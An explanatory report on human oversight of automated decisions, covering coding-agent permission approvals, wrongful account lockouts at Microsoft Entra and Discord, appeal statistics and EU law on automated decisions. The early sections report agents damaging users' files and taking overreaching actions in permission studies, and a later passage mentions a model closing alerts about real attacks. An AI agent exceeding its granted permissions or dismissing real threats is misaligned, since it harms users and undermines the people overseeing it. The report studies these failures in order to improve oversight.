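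People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read the plans.

An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), also found careless approval. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

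*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions shown in permission prompts. The group that had written its own permission rules had the highest approval rate. That group saw prompts only for actions its rules didn't settle, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made people careless.

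Careless approval has led to losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. "Delete 40 files, no backup" would be much easier to judge than a line of code. But clearer prompts won't help much if there are hundreds of them, so it makes sense to save them for actions that are hard to reverse.

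In August 2026, Anthropic moved further away from asking users to approve actions by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A permission with its own remedy

Databases have long used a method called sagas for half-finished jobs. It pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, which runs automatically if a later step fails. Some AI agents use it too, but the compensating actions are usually part of the agent's plan for the job.

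Bhatia and Neuman point out that this fails when one company's agent hands work to another's. The letting agency's agent doesn't receive the user's plan, only a token that specifies what it may do. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the token to include the remedy too. For example, a token that lets an agent reserve $500 of the user's money would also contain the instruction and the authority to release the money if the task fails.

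This would work for reservations and pending charges, but not for the deposit in the proposal's example. Once the user has forfeited the deposit, no instruction in a token can get it back. The proposal also does not specify which company is legally responsible for carrying out the remedy, or how an agent that checks its token offline would learn that the task has failed. A remedy chosen at the start may be out of date when it runs, like the saved copies in the file tests.

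Few agents can currently undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it looked for, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment is rarer still. Until more agents can do this, software should show users what it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that shows which steps the system would reverse and marks the ones it can't.

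Bhatia and Neuman also worry that if mistakes become too easy to undo, developers may let agents guess more often instead of checking what the user wants. Developers would get a smoother product while other people dealt with the failures, which economists call moral hazard. A related claim, that drivers take more risks when they wear seatbelts, remains disputed, and nobody has yet measured the effect in AI agents.

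Letting agents guess more often is reasonable when mistakes are easy to fix. It becomes a problem when the developer counts only the mistakes the software can undo, or ignores the time users spend fixing the rest.

Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently lowering an agent's reputation score each time it triggers a recovery, even if the recovery works perfectly. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near-misses. But a permanent penalty would give developers a reason to avoid triggering recoveries, including ones that users need. Recording every recovery but penalising only agents that need far more than others doing similar work would reduce that incentive.

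## Wrongful lockouts and how they are reversed

False positives usually arrive a few at a time, and an IT department can deal with them between other jobs. But a software fault can flag thousands of harmless people at once. In a company of 10,000 employees, a help desk that can restore 60 accounts an hour could undo a day's 100 wrongful blocks from the sensitive detector in under two hours. If a fault locked out a third of the employees, the last person would wait about 55 hours, even if the help desk worked without a break.

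### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

Microsoft normally logs only metadata about refresh tokens, which keep applications signed in. On Friday 18 April 2025, it noticed that it had been logging the tokens themselves for some users. Anyone who could read the log might have been able to use them. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), Microsoft corrected the logging, cancelled the tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

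Cancelling a token normally just makes the user sign in again, but this time it also generated false alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. Entra rates leaked credentials as high risk, and many employers have a rule that blocks high-risk users, so the alerts triggered those rules. Administrators reported error code 53003, which refers to a customer's access policy, according to TechNadu's *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*. Entra's built-in block for very risky sign-ins has a different code, 50053. A customer without a rule for high-risk users would probably have received the alerts without losing access.

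Microsoft said the alerts occurred between 4 a.m. and 9 a.m. UTC on Sunday 20 April. But the administrator who wrote the Office 365 IT Pros article was locked out on Saturday, and the log shows that Entra cancelled the account's tokens at 05:01 UTC that day. That time falls within the hours Microsoft gave, so the company may have given the wrong date.

The cause is also slightly unclear. The log lists the source of the cancellation as MACE Credential Revocation, a component that distributes warnings about leaked credentials. It had appeared in the customer's system about a minute earlier. Many administrators blamed the launch of MACE, while Microsoft blamed the token cancellation in its statement and didn't mention MACE. Both explanations could be right if Microsoft used MACE to cancel the tokens.

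Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people lost access. TechNadu cites forum posts by an IT provider that saw about a third of its managed accounts locked within an hour, and by an administrator who received over 20,000 alerts overnight. The evidence that the alerts were false is stronger. Microsoft admitted to the press that they were, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) notes that some were for people who sign in without a password. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), an administrator describes users' risk levels going "from zero to high" with no other sign of risk.

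A leaked-password alert is normally one of Entra's most reliable signals, but a fault still triggered false alerts. An employer that had tested the signal for a year and found no false positives would have had good reason to block accounts on it automatically, and its staff would have been among those locked out.

Resetting the password or having an administrator mark the user as safe restored access. Petri advised administrators to check when each user's risk had last changed and to clear only the accounts caught in this incident. Microsoft offers a script that dismisses the risk for every flagged user at once, which is faster when hundreds of people are locked out but would also clear any account that an attacker had stolen.

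### Discord, May to July 2026

Discord checks the images users upload for close matches to known harmful material. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) explains a common way to do this, called perceptual hashing. The software converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours. The values form a fingerprint that stays similar if someone compresses the image, so a slightly altered copy still matches.

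A harmless image can match too if its pattern of light and dark is similar. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images among the uploads that Discord wrongly flagged. Grids may have caused trouble because a chessboard, once shrunk, is little more than a regular pattern of light and dark. But Discord hasn't explained why these images matched, and it also uses machine learning to find child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

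Discord expected false matches, so its software was supposed to pause a user's uploads while a member of staff looked at the image. According to the company's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), a bug made the software ban the account instead. Staff then reviewed the images and cleared the users, but the same bug kept the software from lifting the bans.

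The human reviewers therefore got these cases right, but thousands of users stayed banned for up to two months while Discord's own records showed they had done nothing wrong. A daily check for accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned would have exposed the bug almost immediately.

Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its announcement, plus 200 over the following weekend. Its technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first figure at about 8,000. Discord has over 200 million monthly users, so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000, too few to stand out in overall figures. Discord says it has unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that X users disputed this in a note added to the announcement.

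### The dispute over Meta's bans

Complaints about wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram are harder to assess, because Meta, which owns both, hasn't acknowledged a single fault behind them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. One couple ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

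That month, Meta had said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. The signatures reflect unhappiness with the process, but we can't tell from them how many users were wrongly banned.

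Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that older tools banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised, so those cases aren't evidence against the new ones. But Meta's percentages don't show how many mistakes either group makes. If 13% is the drop in the error rate per decision, the tools would still make more mistakes in total if they made over about 15% more decisions than the staff had. An independent check of a random sample of bans could settle much of this.

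### Locking someone out on purpose

A stranger who can trigger an account lock can lock out the owner. Many services lock an account after several wrong passwords, which anyone who knows the username can enter. Rivals can file false reports against a business to get its account locked. A thief can also take over an account and use it to break the platform's rules, which can get the real owner banned.

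One of the owners in the Meta dispute, who ran a Juneteenth group for 17 years, had her accounts seized by hackers and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

In a workplace, an intruder could use the same trick to lock out the security staff who would respond to an attack, just before starting it. A company that automates its lockouts should therefore identify which of its signals an outsider can fake, and avoid locking anyone out on those signals alone.

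When someone is guessing an account's password, the system can block the device or address the guesses come from and let the owner continue from their usual one. Microsoft's *How To*, a guide to investigating risk, advises companies facing such guessing to configure Microsoft's "smart lockout" so that it doesn't lock accounts unnecessarily. Blocking only the source protects less well when an attacker spreads the guesses over thousands of addresses. The service can then slow down all unfamiliar sign-ins to that account, which inconveniences an owner who is travelling but doesn't lock them out.

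### From the first notice to a repaired score

To get a wrongful lockout corrected, the user has to learn what happened and reach someone who can help. That person has to judge the case correctly and switch the account back on, and every system that acted on the mistake has to stop doing so.

Notice of a lockout should go somewhere the user can still read it. The administrator locked out in the Entra incident found out when they could not sign in to Teams, and Microsoft's service status page showed nothing about the problem. In a real attack, an intruder may be reading the account's messages, and Microsoft warns administrators who contact a user about a suspicious sign-in that the user's email and Teams may be compromised. A phone number recorded before the incident is safer.

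Users can respond to a specific reason, such as "We removed this advert, posted on this date, because it promises a guaranteed income", but "You broke our rules on fraud" gives them nothing to answer. Even a specific reason can mislead. Entra's logs listed leaked credentials as the cause when none had leaked, and TechRadar reports that Microsoft told one administrator the cause was a regional outage, though nobody had logged one. When a vendor discovers that it was at fault, it should correct the reason it gave as well as the restriction.

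People who are locked out need a way to get help that works without the account. Discord told users with remaining problems to reply to its post on X, which helps only people with an X account. Entra's self-service password reset is quicker than calling the help desk, but it requires a working second factor such as a phone app. New employees who haven't set one up, and people who have lost their phones, need an administrator. Checking their identity over a video call or in person is slow, but it is harder for thieves to fool than a question about the account.

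A reviewer needs the original evidence, such as the image or the sign-in record, because the score only repeats the first judgement. If the same model handles an appeal using the same information, it will probably repeat the mistake. An automated appeal may still be useful if the user can add new evidence, such as proof of a trip abroad. A second automated review should use different evidence or a different method, and a person should review the cases it rejects when the loss is large.

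Reversing a wrongful lockout can require corrections in several places. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a user in Romania who challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. The outside reviewers found that the content hadn't broken the rule. They recommended restoring it and removing the "strike" from the user's record, and TikTok did both. If the strike had stayed, the user might have lost the account again over the next small mistake.

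A mistaken flag is harder to reverse once a company has shared it with others. A Discord user who had posted a Minecraft screenshot said the platform had flagged it as child sexual abuse material. In the forum post *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, donn (2026) worries that a proposed EU scanning law would send such matches to the police. Even if Discord lifted the ban, an investigator would still know about the report. A company that shares risk signals should therefore keep a list of who received each one, so that it can send a correction.

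Entra's options for clearing a user's risk look similar to the user but affect later scores differently. "Confirm user safe" marks a false positive. It removes the risk and the detections behind it, and the software relearns what is normal for that person. "Dismiss user risk" is for activity that was correctly flagged as suspicious but was harmless, such as a security test, and Entra will keep flagging similar activity.

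A password reset lets the user back in but records the risk as "remediated", as though there had been a leak to fix. In the April incident, a company that relied on resets would have had hundreds of false alerts that looked like successful defences in its records. Anyone who later judged the rule by those records would have concluded that it worked very well.

### What the appeal figures show

The best public data on reversals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to let users challenge moderation decisions and to publish the results. Users first complain to the platform and can then take the dispute to an independent body at little or no cost. The figures cover removed posts and product listings as well as suspended accounts, but not workplace lockouts.

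The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives totals since the law took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures in the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
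| The platform | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside bodies | First half of 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% |
| Outside bodies | Second half of 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |

Reversal rates differ greatly between platforms, which the averages don't show. In the second half of 2025, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes, that its users file weaker complaints or that it is reluctant to admit being wrong. The 39% figure excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which didn't report their outcomes. The platforms also count complaints differently, and the reversals include partial ones.

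The 85% in the last row is easy to misread, because a high figure for all outside decisions may reflect missing evidence more than bad moderation. Platforms often don't send outside bodies the disputed material, and those bodies then usually decide for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe made 72% of its decisions this way between April 2025 and March 2026. Users won 88% of its cases overall, but 59% of those where its staff saw the content.

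The problem is worst for account suspensions. The centre received over 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 met its conditions. It reviewed fewer than 150 because it didn't get enough material on the rest, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since a platform may find it easier to supply evidence when its case is strong. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't help someone in the position of the Juneteenth group's founder.

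Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that a user gets the account back, because dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs two of the paper's five authors. TikTok's final handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendations in nearly 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms matched them in only about 13%. Decisions at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and a business that has been offline that long may have lost its customers.

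### Why appeals miss most mistakes

Reversal rates can make a platform look worse than it is, while the number of reversals makes it look better. In this invented example, a platform restricts 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. People who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, and the reviewers are usually right.

| | Wrongly restricted | Rightly restricted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
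| Accounts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| Reversals | 240 | 45 | 285 |

Of the platform's restrictions, 10% were wrong, but it reverses 38% of the decisions that users appeal, close to the real average for late 2025. If it divided the reversals by all its restrictions rather than by appeals, it could report an error rate under 3%. Of the 1,000 people wrongly restricted, 760 never get their accounts back.

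Many people have good reasons not to appeal. They may not have seen the notice, may find it easier to open a new account, or may not want to discuss an accusation of child abuse with a stranger. An employee may worry that an appeal will draw attention to them. Someone who uses an account twice a year may find out about the lockout after the deadline to appeal.

Rules against frivolous appeals can discourage honest ones too. Platforms reported about 1.65 million suspensions for repeatedly making "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of them. Maynard notes that platforms reported only 438 suspensions for baseless reports about other people's content. Some limit is reasonable, since spammers can automate appeals and crowd out everyone else. But if a platform's reviewers make mistakes, it will penalise some people whose appeals were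 valid.

### Blocked cases leave no outcome

Wrongful blocks are harder for a service to detect than wrongly allowed sign-ins, which may come to light when money disappears or the owner complains. A block prevents any attack that would have followed, so there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. If the person gives up, the log looks the same whether they were a thief or an employee who put the work off until the next day.

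This problem gets worse if the company trains its next model on the log. Suppose the software blocks every sign-in from a certain country and records each unchallenged block as an attack. The new model will learn that sign-ins from there are nearly always attacks and block them with more confidence. Two employees who move there could be locked out every week, and the log would contain no evidence that the rule is wrong unless they complained and someone recorded the result.

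The company could let a random sample of blocked sign-ins through to see what happens, but that can be expensive. If each has a 1% chance of being an attack and a missed attack costs $50,000, letting 100 through costs $50,000 on average. It is much safer to replace the block with a strong identity check for a random sample. Passing the check suggests that the user is genuine, but genuine users can fail it too.

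Phoning account owners is usually a better way to estimate wrongful blocks than counting complaints. A company that blocks 10,000 sign-ins a month could pick 200 at random and ask the account owners whether they had tried to sign in. If 30 say yes, about 15% of the blocks were probably wrongful, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That would mean between 1,000 and 2,000 wrongful blocks a month. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 33 hours of staff time.

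### Safeguards and what they cost

Staged rollout means applying a change to a small share of accounts first, then waiting to see whether problems appear before continuing. If Microsoft had cancelled 1% of the logged tokens and then waited two hours, locked-out administrators would probably have reported the problem while the other 99% of users were still working. The remaining tokens would have stayed valid for two more hours, which seems acceptable when nobody appears to have stolen them, but much less so during a live attack.

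A small first stage also misses rare faults. At Discord's overall rate of one wrongful ban per 24,000 users, a trial on 100,000 accounts would have produced about four in two months, too few for anyone to notice from the volume of complaints alone.

A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from faults that hit many people at once. If a company normally suspends two accounts a day and sets the cap at 20 an hour, a fault that flags 3,000 employees would lock out 20 of them before the software stopped and called a person. However, a real attack that compromised 60 accounts would leave 40 of them open until somebody answered, and an attacker who knew about the cap could use it up with decoys. Switching to a milder response at the cap, such as requiring a passkey or blocking downloads, is therefore safer than doing nothing.

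A vendor also needs its own cap on how many alerts it sends, because a cap within one customer's organisation can miss a problem that affects many customers. Office 365 IT Pros reported only one blocked account in its whole organisation, which no sensible cap would have caught. Only Microsoft could see that many customers' users had become "high risk" at the same moment.

A cap probably would not have caught Discord's bug. Depending on when in May it began, the bug wrongly banned about 130 to 240 accounts a day, and the 200 bans over the last weekend came no faster than that. Because a steady fault looks like normal activity, finding it requires a check on whether the bans are correct, such as the comparison of cleared and banned accounts.

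Emergency accounts protect against a fault that locks out the administrators who could fix it. Microsoft recommends that each organisation keep at least two highly privileged accounts that belong to no particular person, and use them only when the normal administrator accounts don't work. It also advises excluding them from risk-based rules, since a rule that locked everyone else out would otherwise block these accounts too. Their privileges and this exclusion make them very attractive to attackers. A company can reduce the risk by requiring physical security keys, storing the keys in a safe and setting off an alarm whenever an account is used, but it then has to test regularly that the keys still work and that someone on duty can reach them.

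Automatic expiry ends a restriction after a set time unless someone renews it, much as Purview's risk levels lapse. It doesn't rely on a separate "undo" step, so if Discord's bans had lasted 48 hours by default, the bug that blocked their removal would have kept most users banned for two days instead of weeks. But if reviews are backlogged, real abusers will return when their restrictions expire. Expiry is also wrong for an account whose password has leaked, because the password will be just as dangerous next week. Expiry suits restrictions based on suspicion, while restrictions for a confirmed problem should stay until someone fixes it.

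Random review is the only one of these safeguards that measures how often the system is wrong, and it works for steady faults as well as sudden ones. The review needs to cover restrictions that nobody appealed, along with a second sample of accounts the system left alone, to find the attacks it missed. Most companies can afford the staff time. A less obvious drawback is the loss of privacy, since reviewers have to look at the files, messages or movements of people whom nobody has accused of anything. On a platform like Discord, staff also have to look at more images that may show real abuse. A company can limit both problems by drawing small samples and showing reviewers only what they need to judge each case.

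## Human oversight and the law

People can oversee automatic restrictions in four ways, which differ in what the person can still change. Suppose software flags 500 accounts a day and checking each one takes six minutes:

| Arrangement | What the person can change | Review time per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before each action | Whether the action happens | 50 hours |
| Approval of severe or irreversible actions only | Whether the worst actions happen | 2 hours, if 20 flags call for one |
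| Review afterwards | How long a mistake lasts | 50 hours, or 5 hours for a tenth of the flags |
| Control of policy alone | What happens in future cases | None for individual flags |

A human is in the loop in the first two arrangements and on the loop in the third. In the fourth, a manager can raise a threshold or remove a bad signal, but nobody is available to restore access for an accountant whom the software locked out that morning.

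*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that uses the first arrangement. It investigates suspicious sign-ins and recommends a response, but it can't change anything on the network until a person clicks to approve. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds, which is fast for the software but too short for anyone to check the evidence against an account.

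*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for school and university networks, tested in a laboratory, that divides the work differently. The software can act immediately on a high-risk event if it passes safety checks. A medium-risk event waits for an administrator, and a low-risk one goes on a watchlist. People therefore spend their time on the uncertain cases. This only makes sense if the immediate action is easy to undo, and the prototype puts time limits on its blocks. It also records an administrator's decision separately from what the software then did, which would reveal a bug like Discord's.

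### Fifty hours of review a day

If an analyst spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on reviews, 50 hours of work takes nine people. Covering seven days a week, with holidays and sick leave, takes about 14 employees.

Even that may not be enough at busy times. If 250 of the flags arrive between 9 and 11 a.m., nine people working without a break can check only 180 of them by 11. The last of the other 70 users waits until about 11:45. Reviewing afterwards removes the deadline, but it reduces the work only if the company checks a sample instead of every flag.

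A company can also hire too few analysts. Three analysts could still click through all 500 flags with just over two minutes for each, and the company could truthfully say that a person reviewed every case.

Large security centres receive far more alerts than people can review. Vallabhaneni and colleagues put the typical load at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, most of them false. At six minutes each, even 10,000 alerts would need 167 people on duty. Software has to discard most alerts before anyone sees them, so the people who choose the filters have more influence than those who read the remaining alerts.

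AI models could do some of the reading. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on analysts' work, including sorting 135 real and false alerts. They judged the models by the standard of a junior analyst because they expect automation to help most with junior work. Newer models did much better than older ones, and models have improved since then. But a model that closes alerts can also close alerts about real attacks, as happened in Canale's simulated company, so somebody still has to check a sample of what it closes.

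### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

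Human reviewers may not notice when a risk score treats one group unfairly. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. A reviewer also sees one case at a time, and unequal error rates show up only across many cases.

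Security analysts also face the opposite pressure, since they may learn to dismiss alerts if most are false. Jajodia and colleagues describe this alert fatigue as a familiar problem. Laboratory studies suggest that rarity alone makes people miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock similarly found that people sorting email became worse at spotting malicious messages as those became rarer.

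A reviewer can therefore approve a wrongful lockout or release an intruder. Which mistake is more likely probably depends on the recommendation on the screen and on which mistake gets the reviewer into trouble. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment made the easier choice, and so does an analyst who confirms a block when nobody checks confirmed blocks.

Both mistakes matter when a company works out whether review is worth the money. Suppose 100 of the 500 flags are real attacks, and the software would otherwise block all 500 accounts. The reviewers release 320 of the 400 harmless users, but also one of the 100 attackers. At the earlier cost of $50 for each wrongful block, they save $16,000 a day, while the one released attacker costs $50,000. If a wrongful block costs $500, the same reviewers save $160,000. Review is therefore most valuable where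 a lockout does the most harm to an innocent person, and where the reviewer can learn something the score didn't include, for example by phoning the user.

A company can test its reviewers by adding cases to the queue whose answers it already knows. If it adds 100 harmless cases over a month and the reviewers clear 60, the true rate at which they clear harmless cases is probably between 50% and 70%. The test takes ten hours of their time. How often reviewers overrule the software is a much weaker measure, because a low rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is reading the cases.

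### Who gets the blame

Some researchers argue that weak oversight is worse than none, because it shifts the blame without improving the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having little control over it. An analyst who has two minutes to review each flag is in this position. If the software locks out the wrong person, the company can cite the analyst's approval, even though the company chose the threshold and the staffing.

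In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Green would prefer that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before using either.

One reply is that some reviewers do catch mistakes, as Discord's staff did. A reviewer can also hear an explanation that the signals miss, such as a handover to a client. Another is that people who have lost their income should be able to talk to someone with the power to help, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the software.

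These are good reasons to pay for proper review, but they don't justify two-minute reviews. The critics' argument applies to any company that can't say how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Green's alternative is also incomplete, because a system that passes every test before launch can still develop a fault like Microsoft's in April 2025, and then someone has to be able to overrule it.

### The EU's ban on automated decisions

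The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU (2023)), it applies when three conditions are met:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision is based solely on automated processing.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

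The court treats Article 22 as a ban that holds even if nobody complains. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

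The four arrangements therefore differ in law as well as in cost. If a person really approves each action beforehand, the ban does not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Review afterwards does not avoid the ban, because the software has already made the decision, but it can provide the human intervention that the exceptions require. Controlling only the policy neither avoids the ban nor provides that intervention.

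Human approval has to be more than a formality. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that a team in Kraków had manually investigated each driver it suspected of fraud. In April 2023, the court found that Uber hadn't shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. So the decisions counted as solely automated. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that this reversed the lower court on the point. A company that relies on human approval should therefore record what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

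The existing Article 22 still applies, but it may soon change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers, criticised for moving away from a general ban. Member states resisted, and an April draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the ban and its limited exceptions. The draft also clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier to use. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

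### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on the factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

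In risk-triggered access control, too, a vendor often produces the score and an employer acts on it. If the employer blocks everyone rated "high", the score determines the outcome even more completely than SCHUFA's did. But the legal position may differ if the vendor processes sign-in data only on the employer's instructions, because it isn't then an independent business selling scores to third parties. The employer would normally be responsible for the whole decision. The ruling seems more important for services that share fraud scores between companies, where one firm's rating can shut a person out of several others.

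A second case dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may help.

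A suitable explanation for a lockout might be: "We blocked your account because someone signed in from a new country on an unknown device. The same sign-in from your usual laptop would have led to a phone check."

Such an explanation could also help an intruder. The court addressed a similar problem with trade secrets. A company must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in general just because a trade secret is involved. An employer could make a similar argument about security, but it would struggle to justify withholding the country and device from the employee who used them.

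### Account suspensions in platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives people who drive, deliver or do other jobs through an app stronger protection than the GDPR does. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate their account "shall be taken by a human being". Unlike the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. The directive also covers the self-employed.

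The directive tries to prevent symbolic review. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to overrule the systems' decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing this job, which partly answers Elish's concern about blame. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers.

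Workers also have rights when something goes wrong:

- A platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't.

The last two deadlines can conflict. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the platform must reply by 24 March but correct any mistake by 15 March. A platform that takes the full time to reply could therefore miss the deadline for correcting a mistake.

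These rights to reasons and review apply even when a person makes the decision and software only supports it. They don't apply to workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU law on online platforms, but the rule that a human must decide still covers those workers. Fines can reach the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* tracks their progress. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, a suspended courier may still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

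### The AI Act, Britain and California

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some that employers use to monitor workers' behaviour or to decide on promotion and dismissal. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, overrule it and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

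These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this group of systems as 2 December 2027. It is also unclear which access controls the duties will cover. Software that scores employees for signs of data theft looks like monitoring of behaviour, but a sign-in check for stolen passwords probably doesn't. A simple rule such as "more than 50 downloads a minute" may not count as AI.

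Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Companies can now generally make significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, so a token click shouldn't exempt a company from these rules in Britain either.

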